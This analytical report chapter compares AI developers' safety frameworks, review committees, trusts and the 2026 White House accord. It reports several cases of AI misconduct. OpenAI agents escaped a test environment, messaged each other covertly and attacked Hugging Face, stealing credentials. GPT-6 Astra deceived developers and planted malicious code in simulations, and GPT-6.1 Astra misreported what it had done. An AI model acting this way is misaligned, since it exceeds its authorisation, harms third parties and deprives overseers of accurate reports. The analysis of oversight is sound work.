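Stelling and colleagues, all then at SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from a proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides, who advises and who checks. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for partial treatment with few details, 50% for moderate treatment and 100% for exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all 780 scores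 for consistency.

The overall scores are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The low scores partly reflect how young the field is, since the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. The ranking also depends on what the rating covers. Meta (21%) finished just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) here, but AI Lab Watch, another rating project that looked at much more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

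The companies' governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%, with a median of 20%. The table shows their results on the criteria most closely related to safety review bodies.

| Body or role | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75% | Three at 25%, eight at 0% |
| Management risk committee | G42 90% | Meta 25%, Amazon 10%, nine at 0% |
| Advisory committee | OpenAI 90% | Meta and Naver 25%, Anthropic 10% |
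| Internal audit | Microsoft 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%, Google DeepMind and xAI 10%, seven at 0% |
| External audit | G42 90% | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, Cohere 25% |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver 90% | Anthropic 25%, nine at 10% or below |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic 75% | Google DeepMind 10%, ten at 0% |

In 2025, the developers had not yet copied each other's review bodies much, at least in their frameworks. For most types of review body, one company described the body properly and many others barely mentioned it, and that one company differed from body to body. OpenAI had an advisory group and a board committee but no internal audit. Anthropic had a responsible executive and an outside trust but no standing advisory committee.

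G42's scores need some caution because SaferAI helped write the framework it later graded, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. They also note that companies outside the leading five scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria, and that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, the highest of the four groups. They suggest that governance has an adoption problem, since banks and airlines worked out board committees and internal audit long ago, while risk analysis has an innovation problem, since nobody yet knows how to do some of it for AI. If so, copying could raise scores fastest in governance. But Winter and Szulanski recommended copying a working original, and a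 framework assembled from the best provisions of a dozen others would be quite different. Nobody has run the combination of bodies it would describe, and Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear whether practices that are effective at one company would transfer to another.

### Thresholds and review bodies

METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve policies and accountability in all twelve. The higher count for accountability doesn't necessarily mean that review bodies spread more readily than thresholds, because METR defines accountability broadly, as an intention to set up internal or external oversight. A company can satisfy that with a sentence about consulting experts. One might still expect thresholds to spread more readily, since a threshold is a paragraph of text that requires no action until a model reaches it, while a review body needs people, time and some willingness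 to be overruled.

The more detailed scores support the expectation. METR counted nine companies with thresholds, but for each kind of internal review body, only one or two companies gave enough detail to score above 25%. The comparison is rough because METR recorded only whether a company had thresholds, while the scores are grades from a different source, and many of the thresholds are vague too. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on expressing thresholds in numbers, and several use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful.

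Companies adopted rules about who decides as widely as they adopted thresholds. Ten scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead, but seven scored 10% or less on having a function that can challenge management. It is not surprising that the decision rules spread, since a company can write "the chief executive decides after reviewing the test results" without hiring anybody or giving up any control.

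The large companies that describe their safety review in the least detail are the most interesting, because they surely have the staff for it. Microsoft makes named senior executives responsible for risks and places its framework under the company's ordinary internal audit, but the framework doesn't make clear what the Chief Responsible AI Officer does. Meta mentions a leadership team and consults outside experts "where relevant". xAI describes whistleblower protections and says it may survey employees about future AI developments, but has no board committee worth more than 10%.

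Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that could review safety decisions, including an AGI Safety Council. Version 3.0, from 2025, replaced the names with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and the company's score fell. The councils may have kept meeting as before, in which case the score fell without any change in the protection people got. But a reader of the two versions can't tell whether that happened or whether the innocuous new wording conceals the loss of three review bodies.

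In 2026, this changed mainly through joint pledges. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which had each scored 10% or less on a board risk committee in 2025, were among the companies that signed the White House accord in September, and all four have now promised to have one. Microsoft, which scored highest on internal audit, did not sign, although its chief executive attended the meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

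### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Several frameworks let a company consider its competitors' behaviour when deciding how safe its own model must be. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 said that if another developer had already released a model with a dangerous ability and without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and Anthropic might lower its own requirements. OpenAI had a similar clause. Google DeepMind had none in version 2.0 of its framework but added one in version 3.0. Meta built the comparison into its threshold, which a model crosses only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

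The argument for these clauses is sensible. If a terrorist can already use a competitor's badly guarded model, strict filters on a second model protect almost nobody and may drive honest customers to the developer with weaker safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at this kind of disadvantage.

However, the argument is much stronger for misuse than for accidents. Suppose two developers each run a system with an independent 1% chance of escaping their control. The chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%, so the second developer almost doubles the risk even though the other went first.

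Critics also worry about what happens when every developer has such a clause. Suppose two developers take turns, each allowing itself 10% more risk than the other poses. After ten steps the accepted risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times what it was at the start, though no single step looked reckless. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but the clause about competitors' safeguards doesn't have one. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons does, since it measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and the danger from those tools can't increase.

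Under the clause, a review body must ask whether a model is safe enough and also whether it is much worse than what competitors offer. Its reviewers have their own company's test results but know little about a competitor's safeguards beyond what it publishes. The product team will therefore often be able to claim that the other company is worse, and the reviewers will struggle to show otherwise.

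Companies can make the clause harder to use. In 2025 Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards on these grounds, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the American government to regulate. The 2026 policy has a better rule, which requires approval from people who can refuse. The board and the trust must both approve any case that relies heavily on other developers' risks. Having an outside assessor compare the two companies' safeguards would be a further improvement, because neither company can do so fairly.

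### The pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing training of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 of its policy removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

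This condition suggests one of the reasons. If a company is level with its competitors, pausing alone lets them take the lead and doesn't stop the dangerous work, which people who care less about the danger will then do. Stelling and colleagues also cite an argument, in connection with the change, that rigid commitments can distort the assessment of risk. If a finding of danger automatically halts the company's main project, everyone involved has a strong reason not to reach that finding. Without the automatic halt, the testers may be freer to report what they saw.

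The critics' objection to competitor clauses applies here too. If every developer will pause only when it is well ahead, nobody pauses in a close race, which is when people are most likely to cut corners. A public promise to stop also helped reviewers inside the company. A reviewer who found a safeguard missing could point to the rule and ask why training was still going on. Under the new condition, she must also win an argument about how far ahead the company is, and the commercial staff will know more about that than she does.

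I think the critics have the stronger argument about function, though the old pledge may have been worth less than it seemed. If a company would have dropped the promise once it became hard to keep, the promise offered little protection, and it is better that people know that. Anthropic also published its reasons at length.

xAI did not explain its changes. In February 2025 its draft framework had specific capability thresholds and committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. The final version, in August, had neither, and in many places "would" had become "may". In between, xAI had released Grok 4, a model whose scores on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft thresholds. Perhaps the company had learned that the thresholds were badly chosen. But if it had, a short note would have said so, and Stelling and colleagues reasonably ask companies to publish one with each revision.

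### The accord's four layers and the three lines model

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. The company must have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around hacking and biological and chemical threats. An internal team must check that the controls work and that problems are fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator must assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board must oversee the controls and receive all the reports.

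The National Law Review notes that this arrangement is familiar from other industries, where management runs the controls, others test them and the board oversees the work. The three lines model, which is common in finance, divides risk work in a similar way. In a bank, the traders and their managers form the first line and are responsible for the risks they take. Risk and compliance departments form the second line, which sets limits and challenges the traders. Internal auditors form the third line, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

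The accord's controls correspond to the traders' own duties. Its internal team resembles internal audit, except that it must both judge whether the controls work and ensure that problems get fixed. Internal auditors usually avoid doing both, because they would be judging their own repairs the next year. The accord also has no clear counterpart to the risk department. Nobody is responsible for saying when a model is too dangerous to release even though all the controls work. The external auditor and the board committee are outside the three lines, so having four layers does not mean that the accord covers all three.

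A company could easily fill this gap. OpenAI's advisory group already does this job, and other signatories could set up a similar group alongside their internal teams. But a company that copies only the accord's text will build a system to confirm that its controls operate "as intended", and may never ask whether what it intended was good enough. The accord addresses what the previous chapter called the gap between policy and practice, and leaves the gap between means and ends mostly unaddressed.

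### Whether anyone can stop a release

The accord does not say that anyone may delay or block a model. Its strongest wording, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is that the board committee must "ensure any issues identified are remediated". A company could remediate an issue three weeks after release and still claim to have kept its word, though the wording arguably implies the authority to stop a launch, since a committee without it can't ensure much.

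Suppose an auditor reports, two days before a launch, that the monitoring system misses a quarter of a model's attempts to break into other computers. Under the accord, the committee must receive the report and see that someone repairs the system, but it doesn't have to meet before the launch. The National Law Review notes that the signatories left open what a committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. What happens therefore depends on each company's own rules. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by management, and at Naver, which didn't sign, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision.

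The accord carries no penalties and lets each company choose its auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also sets no single method of testing. It does not require anyone to publish the results. A company could hire a lenient auditor, keep the report private, and truthfully announce that it had met every commitment.

Officials met the companies on 3 December and, CNA reported, set two deadlines in addition to those for the internal team, the auditor and the board committee. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to announce a process for putting their controls in place, and until 31 January 2027 to have minimum standards for those controls. The order is a little strange, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to check. This could work well if the auditors help write better standards, but they would then be auditing something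 they helped design.

The committee meets to review the company's compliance with the accord, which it can do in an hour with a checklist. Observers can learn much more about what kind of committee it is from whether it also examines a real release and asks to see the test results.

### Embedded evaluators

AI developers can copy each other's pledges quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Neither company had yet shown that the arrangement worked, so OpenAI had no working example to copy.

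OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman pledged. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, reporting that OpenAI can in many cases approve research team members and choose which employees they speak to, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to check its judgements, but these points concern the published terms.

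The terms with Apollo Research are the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice if the models did. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

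That is a real advance on the frameworks. All twelve companies scored 0% in 2025 on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and this contract comes closer to such a promise. The clause matters more than whether the arrangement is called "embedded", so any developer copying OpenAI's arrangement should start with it.

Anthropic's version has different weaknesses. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training and talk to staff. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator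 shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

Within about two months, OpenAI and Anthropic had turned the same promise into two quite different arrangements. OpenAI's assessors are specialists with restricted access, while Anthropic's assessor has broad access but a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company. I expect the specialists to find more if OpenAI lets them see the parts of the company they ask about. A refusal would also be informative if the assessors published it.

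### Laws that require a framework

Since 2025, developers have also had legal reasons to publish a framework. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The European code of practice asks its signatories to supply one to the EU's AI Office, and signing the code is one way for a developer to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Both the act and the code cover capability thresholds. The code requires risk levels to be measurable and at least one to lie beyond what the model has already reached. ARC Evals' proposal had thus become close to a legal standard within about two years.

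These rules should make the frameworks even more alike, and may improve the vaguest of them. But California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so every added promise increases the company's legal risk. This gives its lawyers a reason to change "will" to "may" wherever they can. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The European approach reduces the incentive to promise less, because the code sets some minimum content that applies whatever a company promises.

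### Checking the documents against practice

Stelling and colleagues caution that a company will score badly if its document is short, however strong its internal practices, and will score well on a good document even if it doesn't follow through. As an example of poor follow-through, they note that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. The scores also record only whether a framework describes a process, so a company gets credit for a threshold even if it is set far too high to catch anything. Scores like these would not have captured most of the reasons Axon's board failed.

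Third-party compliance reviews could close part of the gap. G42 has promised annual audits of whether it follows its framework, much like Anthropic's yearly reviews. A reviewer with access to the company's records could compare the safeguards the advisory group requested for a release with those still running six months later.

She only needs to check a sample. Suppose a company makes 50 model changes in a year that require a safety review, and skips the review for five of them. If she picks ten of the 50 at random, she has about a 69% chance of finding at least one skipped review, and with 20 the chance is about 93%. But she must choose the sample herself, from a complete list, because the company would choose examples that make it look good.

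A compliance review can only test promises that a company could break. If a framework says that the company "may" invite outside testers, the reviewer has to pass the company on that point whether or not it invited anyone. A company that softens its wording will therefore pass its reviews more easily every year. To prevent this, the reviewer should also publish a list of the commitments she couldn't test because nothing the company did could have broken them. The list would take little work to make, and a developer looking for a framework to copy would learn from it which parts to leave out.

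## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's review bodies have done in practice

Outsiders seldom see the company records that such a reviewer would need, but some became public in 2026. Lawyers questioned the chair of OpenAI's safety committee for the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Investigators published their findings after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company. Anthropic had to describe its governance to investors before it sold shares and listed on the stock exchange. There is now a fair amount of evidence about what OpenAI's bodies have done, but at Anthropic it is still easier to learn what powers the bodies have than how they have used them.

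### OpenAI's committee from 2024 to 2026

On 17 November 2023, before OpenAI's board had a safety committee, it used its strongest power and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

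The board set up its Safety and Security Committee six months later, on 28 May 2024. Two leaders of OpenAI's safety work had resigned earlier that month, and one of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Its nine members were four directors (Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, the chief executive) and five of the company's technical heads (OpenAI, 2024), so six of the nine worked for OpenAI.

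The committee finished its review in September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman and the technical heads were no longer listed as members. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before each major release, and the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. It had already reviewed the tests of the o1 model, which OpenAI was then launching.

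OpenAI's published descriptions of the committee's power have grown stronger since. By February 2025, OpenAI said the committee itself had the authority to delay a release, without mentioning the full board. The strongest description dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have objected, attached conditions.

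Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. When committee members or the corporation's directors decide a safety question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The committee's chair can't sit on the corporation's board, but may attend all its meetings and receives the information the board regularly gets.

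Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the memorandum. The memorandum is more binding than any safety framework. A company can rewrite its framework when it likes, but both parties must agree in writing to end the memorandum, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. The committee's own powers are a little less secure, since the nonprofit can change them if it gives the attorney general advance notice.

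The attorneys general also wanted a second director who serves only the nonprofit. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the corporation's board within a year. Paul Christiano was appointed in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. He is a director of the foundation and a non-voting observer on the corporation's board, so he appears to satisfy Delaware's condition. California's text requires one "current" director besides the chair, and Christiano wasn't a director when OpenAI signed it. Objecting on that basis would be pedantic, since the condition exists to get someone independent onto the foundation's board, and Christiano is independent.

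### The advisory group, the chief executive and the committee

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation about a release, and Altman, or someone he designates, decides. The committee can then step in (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The committee's influence depends heavily on whether it holds a veto or a right of approval. With a veto, a release goes ahead unless the committee acts in time, so a busy or badly informed committee lets everything through. If the committee must approve each release first, management has a reason to bring it the evidence early. The memorandum's wording suggests a right of approval, but "effective" leaves room for a process where not responding counts as approval. The contract, which OpenAI had to give to the attorney general but has not published, would show which applies.

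Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff of two advocacy groups that consider the restructuring a loss for the public, points out that OpenAI last updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, before the restructuring. The framework therefore doesn't mention that the company and the nonprofit are now separate, or that the committee can halt a release the thresholds would permit. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but the advisory group's main duties are in the older one, which lacks that legal backing.

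The best evidence that the committee affects releases is Kolter's testimony of May 2026. He said it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its questions or requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model. He also said nobody had pushed back. A count of blocked releases would not include these delays.

The testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what OpenAI changed as a result. A two-week delay would be valuable if OpenAI spent it repairing a filter, but not if it was only waiting for a document that everyone expected to be fine. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, because management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management was already willing to accept.

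### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, copied private code and stole credentials. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

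Staff had several earlier chances to intervene. The agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May, although the tests were supposed to keep them apart. A team noticed but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on these tests.

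The harm in these events happened during testing, so a body that reviews models only shortly before launch would have acted too late. On paper, the committee's remit is wider. It covers "model development and deployment", and the committee can require safeguards short of a halt. Its members are part-time directors, so it could hardly have decided on 27 June whether to stop one evaluation when the responders needed an answer that day. But months earlier, it could have required that unreleased models with strong hacking skills be monitored whenever they ran. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes or ever considered such a rule.

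OpenAI then paused some training and evaluation as its next flagship model, Astra, approached the framework's "critical" level for cyber operations. On 18 August it announced new safeguards, a forthcoming revision of the framework and a slower pace of training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In every announcement, OpenAI presented the decision as the company's. The committee's only publicly stated role is overseeing the investigation into the attack. It is unknown whether the committee asked for the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards, or whether the company needed its consent to restart.

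The restart reveals more about the committee than the pause does, because managers have their own reasons to pause after a public embarrassment. Ten days after the August announcement, with a flagship model waiting, those reasons were weaker and the commercial pressure to restart was stronger. If the committee set conditions for the restart and somebody checked that they were met, it was doing the job described in the memorandum. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the date of the committee's decision and any conditions, which would not require revealing technical secrets.

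### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model at the critical level for cyber operations. The *Preparedness Framework* set out no safeguards for that level because OpenAI intended to write them before any model reached it. When *Not For Private Gain* was published, shortly before the release, OpenAI had designated Astra as critical but had not yet revised the framework. It was relying on measures such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring. *Not For Private Gain* objects that OpenAI was improvising these measures when it should have taken them from a standard written earlier.

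Improvising has a reasonable defence. Nobody could have known in April 2025 exactly how a model of this kind would behave, and safeguards designed around the real model may fit it better than a guess made seventeen months earlier. But improvising makes the reviewers' job harder. When a standard is written in advance, an advisory group can check the safeguards against it and point out one that is missing. If there is no such standard, the people who want to release the model also describe what would make it safe enough, and the reviewers must argue about both that description and whether the safeguards meet it, close to the launch date.

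Under OpenAI's published rules, the release decision belonged to Altman or his designee, on the advisory group's recommendation. The memorandum also gave the committee enough authority to refuse. Whether the committee cleared Astra is still unconfirmed. If it did, the important details would be what evidence it saw, how long it had, and whether it asked for more than management proposed.

Later tests show why a refusal, or at least stricter conditions, was worth considering. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a report on Astra that the British government's AI Security Institute published on 28 September. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a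 simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, although one of the institute's researchers noted that it also attacked targets it had described as real. The results don't prove that the release was a mistake, but a reviewer who had asked for this test in August would have had worrying findings to discuss.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day the institute published that report, OpenAI said it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what it had done. Jain said that training a model to respect limits may also make it give up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at persisting but worse at staying within bounds.

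The company gave this up to its own disadvantage, the day before its annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson doubts that the announcement was advertising for a dangerously powerful product, as cynics could claim, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about the safety of AI models.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company and the reasons to Jain, and doesn't mention the committee. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that no government took part, which leaves open who inside OpenAI made it. Perhaps the advisory group recommended against release and Altman agreed, or the safety staff withdrew the model before it reached either of them. The committee may also have made clear that it would refuse, in which case it would deserve much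 of the credit even without a vote.

So OpenAI will hold back an important model when its own managers judge that the model isn't ready. But the committee exists for cases where the managers want to release a model and the directors don't. Kolter's two formal requests are the closest thing to evidence about such cases, and he didn't describe either as a fight.

### Anthropic's officer and trust

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, hold day-to-day power. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), the officer approves relevant decisions on training and release, checks major contracts against the policy, interprets its wording and makes sure the work has enough staff. Staff who think the officer has broken the policy can report this to someone else, including a board member.

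The directors and trustees normally become involved later. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, not with each release, so a model can be on sale for some time before the trust receives a full report that covers it. The company also produces a shorter analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than anything it has analysed publicly. Risk reports cover models that Anthropic has deployed, so a model the officer turned down need not appear in one. Outsiders might never learn of a refusal, even if there have been several.

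Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address a weakness in the public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company may lawfully put the public ahead of profit, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the legal form doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to put it first. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust holds a special class of shares that has no economic value but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

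This gives the trust great influence over who runs Anthropic but little over an imminent release. Suppose the trustees learn on Monday that the company will release a model on Friday, and they think it is unsafe. They can call the directors they elected. If those directors don't act, the trustees can replace them, and the new board can instruct or dismiss the chief executive. But a determined management could release the model before the new directors had met.

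The trust can block a decision directly only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models pose. But the officer and the chief executive oversee the report that contains this argument. If they conclude that the model's own risk is low, they don't need to cite competitors, so they don't need the trust's approval. They would have to defend that conclusion to well-informed readers, because at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report.

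A vacancy can also weaken the trust, as happened in 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October of that year. Common shareholders had elected two directors (Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president), investors had elected one, and the trust had elected three. The trust had left a seventh seat empty since May, and so had given up its majority. If its three directors had voted to delay a release and the other three had voted against them, the chief executive would have broken the tie. The agreement that governs the trust was not public, so outsiders couldn't read the conditions under which shareholders might dissolve it.

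The trustees are distinguished, but few of them are specialists in AI. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, the four in office in October 2026 were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, the former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. The fifth, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become an executive at Anthropic. If trustees can expect such offers, those who would like one have a reason not to annoy the management. A waiting period of a year or two between leaving the trust and joining the company would remove most of this problem.

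### The board committee in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in late October 2026, disclosed a third body. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, describes a safety and risk committee of the board whose two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust fills both seats, which gives the members some distance from the founders. Narasimhan also comes from an industry in which outside experts can halt a clinical trial.

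It is unconfirmed what the committee must review and whether it can stop anything. The governance section of the July policy assigns duties to the officer, the board and the trust, but none to a committee of the board. Stokel-Walker asked Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, who would have the last word on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Frazier said he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board. A committee is unlikely to have more authority over releases than the board that created it, so if Frazier is right, the committee's influence probably depends on persuasion.

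The prospectus also gave the founders more power. The seven jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that this lasts until the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, when a 450-day transition begins. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a sound body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

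Founders' control may help safety, because shareholders who want a faster launch can't outvote the founders, who say they take the danger seriously. The structure may protect careful managers from impatient investors very well, but it offers much less protection if the managers themselves become impatient.

### Whether Anthropic copied OpenAI

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, but its main point is that the founders set out to build structures different from OpenAI's. When OpenAI's board fired Altman, worried customers and investors asked Anthropic's general counsel whether the same could happen there, and he told them that it couldn't.

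The dates don't suggest copying either. Anthropic had described its trust publicly by October 2023, before the crisis at OpenAI and seven months before OpenAI formed its safety committee. OpenAI had no trust to copy, but Anthropic's founders probably drew on their experience there, including their view of what not to repeat.

If either company copied the other, the similarity of their later structures suggests it was OpenAI. In 2025 its commercial business became a public benefit corporation, and a separate body with a public mission uses a special class of shares to choose the directors. Anthropic had such an arrangement two years earlier. This is weak evidence, because Delaware lawyers use public benefit corporations and special shares for many purposes, and OpenAI already had a nonprofit that needed some way to keep control. The arrangements also differ in important ways. OpenAI's foundation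 appoints every director and holds about a quarter of the company, while Anthropic's trust elects four of seven directors and owns nothing of value.

Anthropic's board committee is the most plausible case of its copying OpenAI, because OpenAI's committee came first and has a similar name. But Anthropic may instead have followed the White House accord, which it signed a month before the prospectus appeared and which asks for an independent board committee, or the example of large banks, which have had risk committees for years. The date Anthropic's board created the committee would help separate these explanations, and the committee's charter would help more. If the charter let the committee halt a release "even where" the thresholds would permit one, that wording would suggest that Anthropic drew on OpenAI's memorandum.

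### The six requirements compared

The table compares the two companies on the six requirements from the first chapter, as things stood in late 2026.

| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The committee oversees safety in developing and deploying models. Its exact scope is in unpublished documents. | The officer carries out the scaling policy and the trust elects directors. The board committee's duties are unconfirmed. |
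| Access to information | The chair may attend the corporation's board meetings. Whether the committee knew of early escapes by agents is unknown. | The board and trust get risk reports, usually after approval. At least 200 employees see the full text. |
| Expertise | Kolter and Christiano are AI researchers. The members are part-time and have no known staff of their own. | Internal experts draft the reports. The trustees come mostly from other fields. |
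| Independence | Kolter and Christiano serve only the foundation. Most directors also sit on the corporation's board. | Trustees have no financial stake, but one became an executive. The officer is an employee. |
| Stop authority | The committee can halt a release. | The chief executive and officer decide. The board and trust must approve in one kind of case. |
| Follow-up | The committee receives reports on models after release. The results of its two delays are not public. | Later risk reports must record changes to safeguards. An outside firm reviews procedure about once a year. |

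OpenAI has the stronger written stop authority, while Anthropic is more explicit about who reads the risk assessment and what later reports must correct. A developer copying one feature from each should probably take these two, because they address different failures. The power to halt a release is of little use if the committee hears about a problem too late, and informing 200 employees doesn't give them that power.

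### Whether the bodies depend on management's consent

The chair of OpenAI's committee testified in court that it had delayed models. Competitors were releasing their own models at the time, which made every delay expensive. Management can't simply withdraw the committee's legal rights, and two attorneys general can ask what became of them. The company has also shown that it will pause training and abandon a launch. At Anthropic, the trust has chosen directors, who owe their seats to it rather than to the founders, and the company's policy commits it to publishing its reasoning about risk. The bodies at both companies may also deter unsafe proposals, but that deterrence would leave no public record.

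Sceptics reply that all of this happened with management's agreement. OpenAI's committee learns about a model mainly from the leaders who want to release it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff to help oversee the corporation. In the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the corporation is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. This accurately describes where the researchers work, but it is an odd statement from the chair of a nonprofit whose committee holds an approval right over the corporation's safety decisions.

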